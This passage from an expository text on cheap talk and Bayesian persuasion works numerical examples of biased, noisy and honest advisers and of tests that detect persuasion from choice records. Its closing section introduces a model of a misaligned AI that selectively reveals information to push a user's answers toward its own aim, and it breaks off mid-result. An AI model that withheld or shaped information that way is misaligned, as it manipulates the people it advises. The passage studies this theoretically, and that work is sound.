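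When e = 0.1, the ceiling on the conviction rate falls from 60 to 54 percent. The clerk now flags some innocent defendants by mistake, so the prosecutor can deliberately flag only about 36 percent of innocent defendants, down from 43. When e = 0.3, the clerk's mistakes alone flag as many innocent defendants as the judge will tolerate. The prosecutor then does best with a truthful investigation, and the judge convicts 42 percent of defendants. She would convict the same share with an honest laboratory whose test had r = 0.7, so the records would not show that the prosecutor still wants a conviction every time.

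### A biased adviser who knows less

In cheap talk, the effect of noise depends on where it enters. In the first case, the adviser has the unreliable instrument from the start of this section and wants an action b above the truth. His best estimates of ω fill an interval of length q instead of 1, but his preferred action still differs from the receiver's by b. Relative to the range of his estimates, his bias has therefore grown from b to b/q.

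Noise can stop a biased adviser from communicating anything. A perfectly informed adviser with b = 0.12 is worth listening to, and so is an unbiased one with q = 0.4. But the receiver can learn nothing from an adviser with both faults, because his effective bias is 0.3, above the limit of 0.25. In *An inexpert expert*, Carrasco, Carrasco and Yañez (2023) reach the same general conclusion for an expert whose signals might be totally uninformative. His inexpertise acts like a greater conflict of interest and makes the equilibrium less informative. However, their simulations suggest that noise might help if the policymaker and the expert openly disagree about how likely the signals are to be uninformative.

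Some kinds of ignorance help the receiver. Suppose the adviser's instrument is never wrong but shows only which quarter of the range ω is in. If he reports it truthfully, the receiver chooses 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 or 0.875. With b at 0.12, an adviser who sees that ω is in the lowest quarter wants an action of 0.245, which is slightly closer to 0.125 than to 0.375, so he tells the truth. The same holds in the other quarters. The receiver's average squared error is 0.005, compared with 0.035 when the adviser knows ω exactly. The adviser gains as much as the receiver does.

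Because the adviser knows less, he can no longer exaggerate a little. Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, found that the receiver gets the best information when the adviser's own information is imperfect. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) gives a method for choosing what to hide from an otherwise fully informed adviser, and shows that hiding information benefits the receiver whenever it benefits the adviser. But an unbiased adviser with the same instrument would lead receivers to the same four actions equally often, so the analyst could not detect a bias of 0.12 from those actions.

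### Errors that make a biased adviser more informative

*Noisy talk* shows that errors in transmission can help both parties when the adviser is biased. With probability ε, the receiver gets a random message instead of the one the adviser sent, without knowing it. Blume, Board and Kawamura consider a bias of b = 0.1. Without errors, the best equilibrium has two intervals, which meet at 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65, with an average squared error of 0.0308.

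Now let one message in 126 go astray. The adviser can then divide the range into three intervals, with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32. For the middle and upper intervals he uses one particular message each. For the lowest he picks at random from all the others, so a stray message almost certainly looks like one of those. When the receiver gets a message from this last group, there is a 5 in 6 chance that ω is below 0.04, with an average of 0.02, and a 1 in 6 chance that the message is an error and ω could be anything:

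5/6 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.1

After the other two messages, which are never errors, she chooses 0.18 and 0.66.

The third interval is possible because the chance of error raises the receiver's lowest action from 0.02 to 0.1. An adviser who sees 0.04 wants an action of 0.14. If the low message led to 0.02, he would prefer 0.18 and would claim that the number was higher. Since it leads to 0.1, he is indifferent between the two, and an adviser who sees a lower number is content to send the low message. The finer division alone would cut the receiver's error to 0.0280. Because she can't recognise the stray messages, they raise it to 0.0300, which is still below the 0.0308 she would get without noise. For b = 0.1, no system of communication can achieve a lower error than 0.0300, even with an impartial mediator.

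The improvement is small, and in the running example of b = 0.12 it is close to zero. It is larger when the bias is severe. For example, when b = 0.3, no communication is possible without noise. If noise corrupts 10 percent of messages, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser reveals whether ω is above or below 0.116, and the receiver chooses 0.27 or 0.56 depending on the message she receives. Her average squared error is 0.070. It would be 0.083 with bias alone and 0.016 with noise alone, if the adviser reported truthfully. An analyst who measured the error from noise with an honest adviser and subtracted it from the total would therefore attribute 0.054 to bias, which is less than the 0.083 that bias produces on its own.

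*Noisy talk* traces the idea to an example by Roger Myerson. The adviser can send a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and he sends it in just one of two states. The receiver knows the state if the pigeon arrives, but if it doesn't, she can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This doubt makes communication possible where a reliable message would have failed.

These equilibria can occur but need not. Even with a fixed number of intervals, the game with noise usually has a continuum of equilibria, some of them close to those without noise. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) summarises experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim that tested related ideas. In one, they found that randomised response, in which an intermediary only partly reveals which question the adviser was answering, can make advisers significantly more truthful.

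Noise can also allow a biased adviser to lead the receiver to more than a few distinct actions. Blume, Board and Kawamura show that if the error rate ε is greater than twice the bias b, there is an equilibrium in which each number at the low end of the range leads to its own action. For b = 0.12, this requires an error rate above 24 percent. The receiver then chooses exactly 0.12 more than the truth whenever a low number arrives without error, because allowing for a possible error moves her action towards 0.5 by the amount the adviser wants.

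### An adviser who may know nothing

An adviser can also be uninformed and still want the receiver to act a certain way. In *Bayesian Bullshit*, Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) model such an adviser, borrowing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for someone who neither knows nor cares about the truth. Most of the time, the receiver faces an informed adviser with bias b. Otherwise, she faces an uninformed one who wants her action to be as high as possible, or as low as possible, whatever the state. She can't tell which one she has. Advisers can send one of two messages, low or high, and the uninformed adviser always sends the one that suits him.

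His presence changes what the informed adviser says. If some high messages come from people who know nothing, the receiver responds to them less strongly, and the informed adviser becomes readier to send one. Uninformed advisers who push for low actions do the opposite. They make the low message lead to a higher action, so the informed adviser sends it more often. With b = 0.2 and an uninformed adviser one time in ten, their formulas give:

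| Uninformed adviser | Cut-off between messages | Receiver's actions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.55 | 0.061 |
| Wants high actions | 0.09 | 0.05, 0.54 | 0.064 |
| Wants low actions | 0.23 | 0.24, 0.61 | 0.054 |

In the last row, the receiver is better off even though a tenth of her advisers have no information. This doesn't happen at every level of bias. With b = 0.12, the same share of uninformed advisers would raise her error from 0.035 to 0.041.

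Srivastava and colleagues also show that an uninformed adviser differs from an informed one with a very large bias, because the biased adviser may still send the low message when the number is low enough. In an earlier model, from *Strategic Transmission of Costly Information* (Austen-Smith, 1994), only an informed adviser can speak, but he can also choose to stay silent. Silence could then mean either ignorance or a low number, and communication survives at levels of bias that would otherwise end it, as with Myerson's pigeon. In Horner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, a judge chooses between an expert and a quack who both want to be selected. They found an equilibrium in which the expert is honest even though the judge favours more extreme claims.

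Mixtures of this kind can leave some evidence in the receiver's actions. In Crawford and Sobel's model with evenly spread states, a receiver who takes only two actions takes two that are 0.5 apart, whatever the bias. When some advisers are uninformed and want low actions, the gap in the table is 0.37, so an analyst would know the plain model was wrong. But she wouldn't know why, because stray messages also narrow the gap. With b = 0.3 and one message in ten going astray, it was 0.28.

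## Can the distribution of actions alone prove that advice is biased?

The distribution of actions alone can't prove that advice is biased, as long as the receiver understands her adviser and the analyst sets no limits on what an honest adviser might know. For any biased adviser, some honest adviser with the right gaps in his knowledge would lead receivers to the same distribution of actions. The honest adviser with random readings matched his biased counterpart only in the mean and variance of the actions, so plotting the actions could distinguish them, but an honest adviser with different gaps in his knowledge would match the whole distribution.

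### An honest double for every biased adviser

The argument has four steps.

1. Take any biased adviser and write down how likely he is to send each message m in each state ω. Call this rule σ(m | ω). It could come from cheap talk, from a committed investigation or from some other game.
2. The receiver's posterior after a message depends only on her prior and on σ. The adviser's motives matter to her because they help her work out σ, but once she knows σ they tell her nothing more.
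3. Since σ gives the probability of each signal in each state, it is also an information structure. So imagine an honest adviser whose instrument shows m with probability σ(m | ω). He knows nothing else about the state, wants whatever the receiver wants, and passes the reading on. Like the honest adviser with random readings, he has no reason to distort it.
4. The receiver has the same prior and faces the same σ as before, so she takes the same action after each message. The honest adviser therefore produces exactly the same distribution of actions as the biased one.

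This follows from the definitions of an information structure and a Bayesian receiver. Bergemann and Morris's *Information design* uses a similar idea to read a single mathematical problem in two ways. On the literal reading, a real designer commits to the information structure that suits her best. On the metaphorical reading, which the paper emphasises, there is no designer, and an analyst uses the problem to describe how people might act under many different information structures.

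In the number example with b = 0.12, the biased adviser knows ω but reveals only whether it is above or below 0.26. An honest adviser whose instrument can detect only this would report the same thing, and he would be telling receivers all he knows. Receivers choose 0.13 or 0.63 in the same proportions with either adviser.

The prosecutor's double is an honest laboratory whose test has the same error rates as his investigation. The two are especially close because the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model must also report truthfully, so his bias affects only which investigation he chooses. The match also requires the judge to convict when indifferent after the laboratory's report, as after the prosecutor's.

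Recording the true state wouldn't help tell the advisers apart. Both share the rule σ, which determines how often each message arrives in each state, and therefore how often receivers take each action there. When ω is 0.4, for example, receivers choose 0.63 with either adviser. Recording the messages wouldn't help either if the honest adviser used the same words. Records that include the true state do allow sharper tests of particular models of persuasion, but the honest adviser would pass any test that the biased one passed.

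The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a given model may have no biased adviser who produces the same distribution of actions as an honest one. An honest adviser's random readings lead receivers to a continuous range of actions, which no adviser with a positive bias can do in the basic cheap-talk model. An analyst who saw that range could reject that model of bias, but she could not reject honesty from any pattern of actions that a biased adviser produces.

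### Honest doubles that are hard to believe in

An analyst may reasonably suspect an adviser of bias without proof. When b is 0.04, the biased adviser divides the range into intervals of length 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. An honest adviser who led to the same actions would need an instrument with four grades of exactly those widths, each 0.16 wider than the last. Few real instruments look like that, so most people would find bias the more plausible explanation. But that judgment would depend on what they know about instruments, which the actions don't show.

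How strongly the analyst should suspect bias depends on what she believed before she saw the actions. Suppose receivers take two actions, 0.13 and 0.63, so she infers that the boundary is at 0.26. She had thought that an honest adviser's boundary was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that a biased adviser would use two intervals and have a bias b equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. With two intervals the boundary is at 0.5 − 2b, so she expected a biased adviser's boundary to be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. A boundary close to 0.26 is therefore twice as likely with a biased adviser as with an honest one, and the odds of bias double.

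The odds of bias don't rise further as the record grows, because a few observations reveal the boundary and later ones only repeat it. If the analyst had known that most honest instruments in the field switch at about 0.25, the same record would have lowered those odds.

### What actions can refute

Some action distributions are impossible with any adviser. In *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*, Doval and Eilat (2023) asked which distributions a Bayesian receiver could produce if she had some kind of information before she acted. Their theorem, which has two conditions, assumes that the analyst knows the receiver's prior and payoffs.

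The receiver's prior puts one condition on how often she can take each action. Each action is best for her only at certain beliefs, so for each action there is a lowest probability she could give to a particular state and still want to take that action. The average of these minimums, weighted by how often she takes each action, can't exceed her prior probability of the state, because her posteriors must average to her prior.

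The other condition applies the same reasoning to payoffs. Information can change which of two actions the receiver prefers, but the expected advantage of one over the other must average to its value at her prior. Each action she takes limits how large that advantage could have been when she took it. The average of these upper limits, weighted by how often she takes each action, can't be smaller than the advantage at the prior.

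For the judge, the condition on beliefs reproduces the ceiling of 60 percent. If c is the share of defendants she convicts, it requires

0.5 × c + 0 × (1 − c) ≤ 0.3

so c is at most 0.6. The matching condition for innocence is 0.5 × (1 − c) ≤ 0.7, which is true at any conviction rate. Doval and colleagues show that with only two states the condition on beliefs is sufficient as well as necessary. Every rate from 0 to 60 percent is therefore possible with some information.

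The largest share of defendants the judge can convict depends on how she weighs the two kinds of mistake. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, and the share of guilty defendants g is smaller than t, that maximum is g/t. For example, a judge who thinks convicting an innocent person is 7/3 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one has a threshold of 0.7, so if g is 0.3, she can convict at most 43 percent of defendants.

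Doval and Eilat originally stated the theorem for any finite number of states, but their later paper with Tianhao Liu and Yangfan Zhou corrects it: the two conditions are sufficient only when there are at most three states. The later paper's counterexample has four states and two actions. An investor can stay out of a deal and get 0, or enter it and lose 9, lose 5, lose 1 or gain 5, depending on the state. If the probabilities of these outcomes are 1, 78, 1 and 20 percent, no information could lead her to enter more than about 41 percent of the time, because she must at least break even on average when she enters.

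A record in which she enters half the time still satisfies both original conditions. The condition on payoffs allows for an investor who, whenever she stays out, is certain that entering would lose her 9, although a loss of 9 almost never happens. Doval and colleagues add the inequalities needed to exclude such cases in all problems with two actions and in some with more.

For the receiver who picks a number, the test compares averages. The lowest tenth of the true numbers average 0.05, so the lowest tenth of her actions can't average less than that. In general, the lowest share s of her actions must average at least s/2, and all of them together must average 0.5. Suppose a receiver chooses 0 a tenth of the time, 1 a tenth of the time and 0.5 otherwise. No information could produce this pattern, because the lowest tenth of her actions average 0, even though the mean is 0.5 and the variance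 is 0.05, well below the limit of 0.083. Actions pass the test in every cheap-talk equilibrium, and also whenever the adviser is honest and the receiver understands the advice.

### A conviction rate above the ceiling

Suppose a court convicts 65 percent of defendants, which is above the ceiling. Then at least one of the analyst's assumptions is false. This doesn't show that the adviser is biased, because the ceiling is the same for any adviser, honest or not.

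The analyst may have the wrong prior, since a conviction rate of 65 percent is possible if at least 32.5 percent of defendants are guilty. The analyst may also be wrong about the payoffs, since the same rate is possible if the judge convicts at a posterior of 0.46 instead of 0.5. Or the judge may not be Bayesian, as the analyst assumed. She might trust her evidence too much, which could happen with either a slanted investigation or a poor test.

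An analyst who doesn't know the prior can conclude much less. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) describes an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40 percent of defendants and that the judge considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. If zealous prosecutors won those convictions, half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, so 20 percent of all defendants were guilty. If reluctant prosecutors sought as many acquittals as possible, all of the convicted defendants and half of the acquitted ones were guilty, so 70 percent of all defendants were guilty.

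If the advice had been perfect, the guilty share would have been 40 percent. The conviction rate is therefore compatible with a slant towards conviction, towards acquittal, or neither. Rosenthal also shows that a single fixed signal can explain any record that a mixture of zealous, reluctant and fair prosecutors can, so the analyst can't tell from the conviction rate whether the court had one kind of adviser or several.

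Sometimes an analyst does not need the prior. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) gives an example in which a chief executive can pay 1 to start a project and later pay another 1 to finish it. A finished project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. Some executives start and then pull back, which loses 1 for certain, when staying out would have lost nothing. Their choices can still be reasonable, because bad news may have arrived after they started.

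At most two-thirds of executives can rationally start a project and then pull back. A rational executive starts only if she expects at least to break even. Pulling back loses her 1 and finishing gains her at most 2, so at least one executive must finish for every two who pull back. No prior and no flow of information could explain a larger share. A consultant who earned a fee for every project started couldn't push the share above two-thirds, and an honest forecaster could reach it. If a third of projects have good conditions and the forecaster learns which ones only after the first payment, executives are indifferent about starting. If they all start, two-thirds will pull back.

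### The same information in two courts

The honest double matches the biased adviser in one decision problem, but it may not when receivers face a second one. *Counterfactuals with Latent Information* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2022) shows with an example how much a change in the stakes can reveal. A worker decides whether to take a job that is equally likely to leave her better or worse off by 1. In either case she makes the right choice 75 percent of the time.

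The worker might have a signal that is always 75 percent reliable, or she might know the answer half the time and toss a coin when she knows nothing. Both explanations imply the same choices in each state. If the payoff from the job rises by 0.1 in every state, a worker who sometimes knows nothing will take the job whenever she is ignorant, so she takes it 75 percent of the time instead of 50. A worker with the steady signal won't change her behaviour, because she expects to lose 0.5 after bad news and the extra 0.1 doesn't offset that.

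The same method can separate the prosecutor from his honest double. Suppose a lenient court convicts if the posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and a strict court convicts if it is at least 0.7. In both, 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs a separate investigation for each court. For the strict court, he still flags every guilty defendant but flags only about 18 percent of innocent ones, because the judge there would ignore a less reliable flag. Out of 100 defendants in each court, he gets:

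| | Lenient court | Strict court |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior needed to convict | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Guilty defendants convicted | 30 | 30 |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 30 | 13 |
| Total convicted | 60 | 43 |

An honest laboratory that supplies the same information to both courts can't produce these figures. If the lenient court convicts 60 percent of defendants, the posterior probability of guilt must be exactly 0.5 in every conviction, because anything higher would push the average over all defendants above 0.3. The laboratory's evidence therefore never raises the probability of guilt above 0.5, and the strict court, which needs 0.7, convicts nobody. This is true of any information structure that yields a 60 percent conviction rate in the lenient court, however many results its tests can give.

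Bergemann and colleagues have a general way to derive such limits, which is to imagine one person making both decisions from the same evidence. Here, one judge would apply both standards to each defendant. She could never convict by the strict standard and acquit by the lenient one. (Doval and colleagues use the same observation in an example of their own.) Let x be the share of defendants she would convict by both standards and y the share she would convict only by the lenient one. Her posteriors are at least 0.7 for defendants in x and at least 0.5 for those in y, and they must average to 0.3 over all defendants:

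0.7x + 0.5y ≤ 0.3

The lenient court convicts x + y and the strict court convicts x. The inequality therefore sets a limit on the strict court's rate for each rate in the lenient court:

| Convicted in the lenient court | Most the strict court can convict with the same information |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0% |
| 55% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 45% | 37.5% |
| 43% or less | the same share as the lenient court |

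The prosecutor's 60 and 43 percent are far outside these limits, so small errors in measuring the rates wouldn't change the conclusion. If the strict court convicts 43 percent, the lenient court can't convict more than 43 percent on the same information.

The limits also apply to an honest adviser who words his advice differently for each court. On identical evidence, he might tell the lenient judge to convict and the strict judge to acquit, because he wants each to reach the right verdict by her own standard. The rates would still stay within the limits, because the limits depend on what he knows, not on how he phrases his advice.

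But a biased adviser can pass the test. If the prosecutor had to use one investigation for both courts, and each court heard the same number of cases, he would do best with the investigation designed for the strict court. He would win convictions in 43 percent of cases in both courts, and the analyst would have no grounds to reject the hypothesis that the laboratory is honest.

A second receiver's actions can also reveal that the number adviser is biased. Suppose he also advises someone who, like him, wants her action to be 0.12 above the truth. He has no reason to be vague with her. If they reach the most informative equilibrium, she learns ω exactly and her actions vary continuously. With the honest adviser, who can detect only whether ω is above 0.26, she would still take only two actions.

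### If accuracy differs between the courts

One objection to the two-court test is that an honest adviser might know more in one court than in the other. The strict court might try graver charges, for which the police collect more evidence, or its judge might order extra tests because she is harder to convince. A laboratory that wrongly flags 43 percent of innocent defendants in the lenient court and 18 percent in the strict one would produce exactly the same results as the prosecutor.

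Economists disagree about whether to hold information fixed across the two problems. Bergemann and colleagues do so in their main results. They contrast this with an "unrestricted-information" approach, which keeps the prior fixed but lets information vary freely. Other researchers have used that approach to study auctions and firms' decisions to enter a market. It only requires each court's conviction rate to stay within that court's own ceiling. The prosecutor's rates do, so honest advice could still explain them.

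Honest error could still explain both rates, but only if the laboratory were strange. Both rates are exactly at their ceilings, so each judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting every time she convicts, and the laboratory's work is worthless to both courts. An honest laboratory could be that poor, but it would have to be poor to a different degree in each court, producing exactly as many false flags as the judge there would tolerate. The prosecutor chooses his investigations to match each judge's threshold, while nothing about honest error makes it do so. The coincidence would be harder to accept if a third court, with a threshold of 0.9, convicted 33 percent, which is again the ceiling.

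To get stronger evidence than a suspicious coincidence, an analyst has to keep the adviser's knowledge fixed. She could change what the adviser stands to gain while keeping the same court. If she can't, she could assign cases to the two courts by lottery after the laboratory has finished collecting its evidence but before the adviser writes his report. The lottery can't affect what he knows, and the courts will receive the same mix of cases. Conviction rates outside the limits would then be hard to reconcile with an honest adviser whom both judges understand. But if he could run more tests after learning which court would hear the case, his knowledge could again differ between the courts.

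## What changes when the true state is recorded alongside the action?

Suppose the analyst knows which defendants were guilty, and so can see how often the judge convicted guilty defendants and how often innocent ones. The analyst still can't prove from this record that the prosecutor advising the judge is biased, because an honest adviser whose noisy advice followed the same pattern would have produced the same record. But the record shows whether the judge used the advice well, and it can sometimes rule out that anyone designed the advice to influence her.

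### The belief behind each verdict

The analyst begins by sorting the cases by action. For each action a, the *revealed posterior* of a state ω is the share of cases with that state among all the cases in which the receiver took a:

revealed posterior of ω after a = P(a and ω) / P(a)

With the prosecutor, the revealed posterior of guilt is 0.5 for convictions and 0 for acquittals. With an honest laboratory whose test is right 80 percent of the time, it would be 0.63 for convictions (24 of 38) and 0.10 for acquittals (6 of 62).

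The revealed posterior is the judge's average belief when she convicts. The record doesn't show whether she held that belief every time or convicted some people at 0.9 and others at 0.6.

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, use such records to test whether people choose well given what they know. Their condition, *no improving action switches*, asks whether the receiver could have done better by replacing one action with another every time she took it. For every action a that she takes and every alternative b, it requires

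Σ P(a and ω) × u(a, ω) ≥ Σ P(a and ω) × u(b, ω)

where u is her payoff and the sums run over the states. The prosecutor's judge passes, though with nothing to spare on the convictions, since acquitting all 60 people would have given her the same 30 just verdicts. Convicting the 40 people she acquitted would have turned 40 just verdicts into none.

Now suppose that 25 of the 60 people she convicted were guilty and 35 were innocent. The conviction rate is the same, so the record still satisfies the conditions that Doval and colleagues derive for records without the state. But acquitting all 60 would have raised the number of just verdicts among them from 25 to 35, so no advice, honest or slanted, could lead a Bayesian judge with these payoffs to produce this record.

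When the prior isn't even, only one comparison matters, as Caplin and Martin (2011) show in an early draft of their paper. If a judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3, the rate at which she convicts innocent defendants can be at most 3/7 of the rate at which she convicts guilty ones. Advice from the prosecutor puts her exactly at that limit, and so does advice from an honest laboratory with an accuracy of 0.7.

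### Why honest advice survives

Caplin and Martin proved that a record is consistent with optimal choice under some private information if and only if it satisfies their condition. The condition is necessary because, if the judge takes the best action at every belief she holds, each action is also the best on average over the cases in which she takes it.

Conversely, the analyst can use the record to define an honest instrument that indicates "convict" in each state exactly as often as the judge convicted. If the condition holds, a judge who followed this instrument would be choosing optimally, so the analyst can't use the record to rule out honest advice without restricting the errors an honest adviser might make.

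The condition assumes that receivers understand what they hear, so it can fail even when the advice was honest. In their 2011 draft, Caplin and Martin justify this assumption by imagining people who have learned from experience how their perceptions relate to consequences. A judge who seldom learns which of her verdicts were wrong has had little of this experience.

Because the prosecutor leaves the judge exactly indifferent, sampling error will push the share of guilty people among those she convicts below one half in about half of all finite samples. With 600 convictions, the share would typically miss one half by about 2 percentage points. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule from earlier experiments that passes a subject only if no more than 5 percent of resampled records violate the condition. The judge would almost always fail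 that rule, even though she chose as well as anyone could. Analysts who suspect persuasion should instead reject the condition only when the record violates it by a statistically significant margin.

### A test for a persuading adviser

Mensch asks when a record could come from an adviser who commits to the information that suits him best. To answer this, the analyst needs the prior, the receiver's payoffs and her choices in each state, but doesn't need to know what the adviser wants. Earlier laboratory experiments on persuasion mostly tested advisers whose payoffs the researchers knew.

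Without a further restriction, that freedom would make the test empty. An adviser who is indifferent between all actions is content to give any advice, so he could explain every record that satisfies Caplin and Martin's condition. Mensch therefore requires the adviser to gain from persuasion, meaning that he informs the receiver only if he strictly prefers this to telling her nothing. The restriction excludes little, since Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that exact indifference between the two is a knife-edge case.

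His main example has two states and four actions. He gives only the numbers, but they could describe a doctor who must decide what to do about a possible infection:

| Doctor's action | Probability of infection at which it is best |
|---|---|
| Send the patient home | 0 to 0.2 |
| Monitor | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Prescribe a drug | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Operate | 0.8 to 1 |

The prior is 0.5, so without advice the doctor would monitor everyone. With advice, she monitors some patients, for whom the revealed posterior is 0.4, and prescribes the drug to others, for whom it is 0.8. The posteriors must average to 0.5 across all patients, so out of 100 patients she monitors 75, of whom 30 are infected, and prescribes the drug to 25, of whom 20 are infected.

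To see whether an adviser could have designed this, suppose he splits the 75 monitored patients into two groups. For 25 of them, 5 of whom are infected, he leads the doctor to a belief of 0.2. For the other 50, 25 of whom are infected, he tells her nothing, so her belief stays at 0.5. Her belief of 0.4 for all 75 patients has been replaced by 0.2 for a third of them and 0.5 for the rest. She is willing to monitor at both beliefs, so she still monitors 75 patients, 30 of them infected. If the adviser cares only about her actions and the state, he is exactly as well off as before.

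But he is now telling the doctor nothing about half of her patients. If he gains from persuasion, he would do better than the split by giving her his original advice about those 50. The split was worth as much to him as the original advice, so the original advice wasn't his best. This rules out every adviser who gains from persuading, whatever his preferences.

Mensch also gives payoffs for one possible adviser. The adviser gets 0.2 on average if he says nothing and 0.5 from the recorded advice. Giving the original advice about the neglected half would raise this to 0.65. If he repeated the step indefinitely, he would approach his best scheme, which leads the doctor to beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often and gives the adviser 0.8.

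Mensch's second axiom generalises the argument. It rules out any rearrangement of the receiver's beliefs that keeps each action equally frequent in each state but leaves her at the prior in some cases where the original advice moved her away from it. When the record covers several decision problems, the frequencies only need to stay the same on average across them. Mensch proves that a record is consistent with an adviser who gains from persuasion if and only if it satisfies both this axiom and Caplin and Martin's condition. An analyst can check both with linear programming, because only finitely many beliefs matter for each action.

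### The judge under the same test

With a single decision problem, the second axiom reduces to a check on the action the receiver would take without advice. If she still takes that action after informative advice, her revealed posterior must be as far from the prior as it can be without making another action better. The doctor's revealed posterior of 0.4 fails this check because it could have moved to 0.2.

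Without advice, the judge would acquit. The furthest her belief in guilt can move while she still acquits is to 0, so an adviser passes the test if she never acquits a guilty defendant. The prosecutor passes. The laboratory with an accuracy of 0.8 fails, because 6 of the 62 people she acquits are guilty. The analyst could regroup those 62 into 42 people whom the judge knows to be innocent and 20 about whom she has learned nothing, 6 of them guilty. Anyone who designed the laboratory's test and gained from its results would have found out more about those 20.

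Passing Mensch's test does not prove bias, because a perfect laboratory test would also pass. An adviser who shared the judge's aim of just verdicts, and could choose any laboratory test, would choose a perfect one. The laboratory's record therefore shows only that something limited its information.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the adviser is unbiased either. When a careless clerk reverses a tenth of the prosecutor's results, the judge acquits 3 guilty people out of 100 defendants, and the record fails the test. The prosecutor still wants convictions just as much, but he no longer controls exactly what the judge learns. An adviser who engages in cheap talk also lacks this control, because he can't commit to a scheme. The test can therefore reject persuasion when the advice was strategic in another way.

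### Advisers who care only about the action

The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and many suspected advisers are like him. A salesman, for example, may want a sale whether or not the product suits the customer. Mensch has a simpler and stricter test for such advisers. The rearranged beliefs need to preserve only how often the receiver takes each action overall, so more rearrangements are possible and more records fail the test.

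He illustrates this with three equally likely states and a receiver who always takes the right action, which is different in each state. An adviser who shared her aims would produce this record. But an adviser who cared only about her actions could get each action just as often with much less information. A third of the time, the adviser could tell her nothing, and she would take her default action. The rest of the time, the adviser could make her two-thirds sure of one of the other two states, which is enough for her to take the matching action. If the adviser gains from persuasion, he would then want to persuade her in the cases where he had said nothing.

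For the judge, only the maximum conviction rate of 60 percent passes. The perfect test gets 30 guilty people convicted, but the adviser could also get 30 convictions by flagging 15 guilty and 15 innocent people. He could then clear 20 others as certainly innocent and say nothing about the remaining 50, which would leave room for more convictions. The same reasoning applies to any rate between 0 and 60 percent.

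The test is too strict to apply literally. For example, a prosecutor who flagged slightly fewer innocent defendants, to avoid relying on the judge's indifference, would fail it. Mensch accepts that choices are noisy and any application must allow for some error. The tests also need many decisions by people with the same preferences, and such data are hard to collect outside the laboratory. He suggests that a news website's records of which stories users click might come close to providing such data, if the company frames its stories to suit a political slant.

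### What the advice was worth

Optimal persuasion is thus an easier explanation to refute than honest advice. The analyst can refute honest advice only by assuming something about how an honest adviser gets his information.

One such assumption is that information costs money and an honest adviser buys it only if it helps the receiver. The prosecutor's investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate, so an honest adviser who knew this wouldn't have paid for it. The inference of bias is weaker if the adviser could have misjudged the test before buying it. A laboratory with an accuracy of 0.7 doesn't help the judge either, but its owner may have expected it to be better. Valuable advice doesn't prove honesty, since the receiver who picks a number does better with a mildly biased adviser than with none.

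A stronger test compares two decision problems. Caplin and colleagues describe a condition from earlier work by Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, *no improving attention cycles*. If V₁(I₂) is the value in problem 1 of the information that the receiver had in problem 2, the condition for two problems is

V₁(I₁) + V₂(I₂) ≥ V₁(I₂) + V₂(I₁)

Swapping the information between the problems doesn't change the total cost, because it is still the same two pieces of information. So if someone chose the information well, the swap can't raise its total value.

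Caplin and colleagues apply this to an experiment in which people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. People answered correctly 67 percent of the time when a correct answer earned 5 points, and 71 percent of the time when it earned 40. Using the better information for the small prize would have gained about 0.2 points, and using the worse information for the large prize would have lost 1.6. The data pass the test because swapping the information would have lost points overall.

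The prosecutor's investigations for the lenient and the strict court don't. If acquitting a guilty person costs 1 in both courts, convicting an innocent one costs 1 in the lenient court and 7/3 in the strict one. The cost of mistakes per 100 defendants is then:

| | Lenient court | Strict court |
|---|---|---|
| With the investigation designed for that court | 30 | 30 |
| With the investigation designed for the other court | 13 | 30 |

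Swapping the two courts' investigations would greatly benefit the lenient court and leave the strict court no worse off. The strict court would ignore the lenient court's investigation and acquit everyone, so its loss would stay at 30. An honest laboratory that chose its accuracy for the judges' benefit and faced the same costs in both courts could not have chosen these two investigations. This partly answers the objection that honest accuracy might differ between the courts. The test wouldn't apply if evidence was harder to get in the lenient court, because the costs would then differ.

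Mensch shows that a record can pass either kind of test and fail the other. The doctor's record, which no persuader could have produced, fits a doctor who gathered costly information herself. In another of his examples, a receiver learns the state perfectly in one problem, where this is worth 0.19 to her, and learns nothing in a second, where it would be worth 0.33. Someone gathering information for her benefit, with the same information costs in both problems, would not do this, but an adviser might if he wanted her informed only in the first.

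A stricter condition would require that no swap improve even one problem. This would suit an honest adviser who could choose freely from a fixed set of instruments without effort or expense. The ball experiment fails the condition because people judging for the small prize could have used the better information. Caplin and colleagues also reject it for recognising shapes and counting dots, though not for judging angles. They report that an algorithm trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays fails it too, while passing both of the weaker conditions. None of these cases had a strategic adviser, so failing the stricter condition is poor evidence of one.

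### How much a misaligned AI can help

The prosecutor's advice does not help the judge, but a persuader can be useful when one message informs several decisions. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, set a limit on how useful it can be. In their model, the state is a string of n bits, such as the answers to n yes-or-no questions. The receiver guesses every answer and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI knows all the answers, commits to a rule for what it reveals, and wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible.

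Let R₀ be the number of correct guesses she expects from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI uses a rule that is best for its own aim, she can expect at most

(n + R₀)/2

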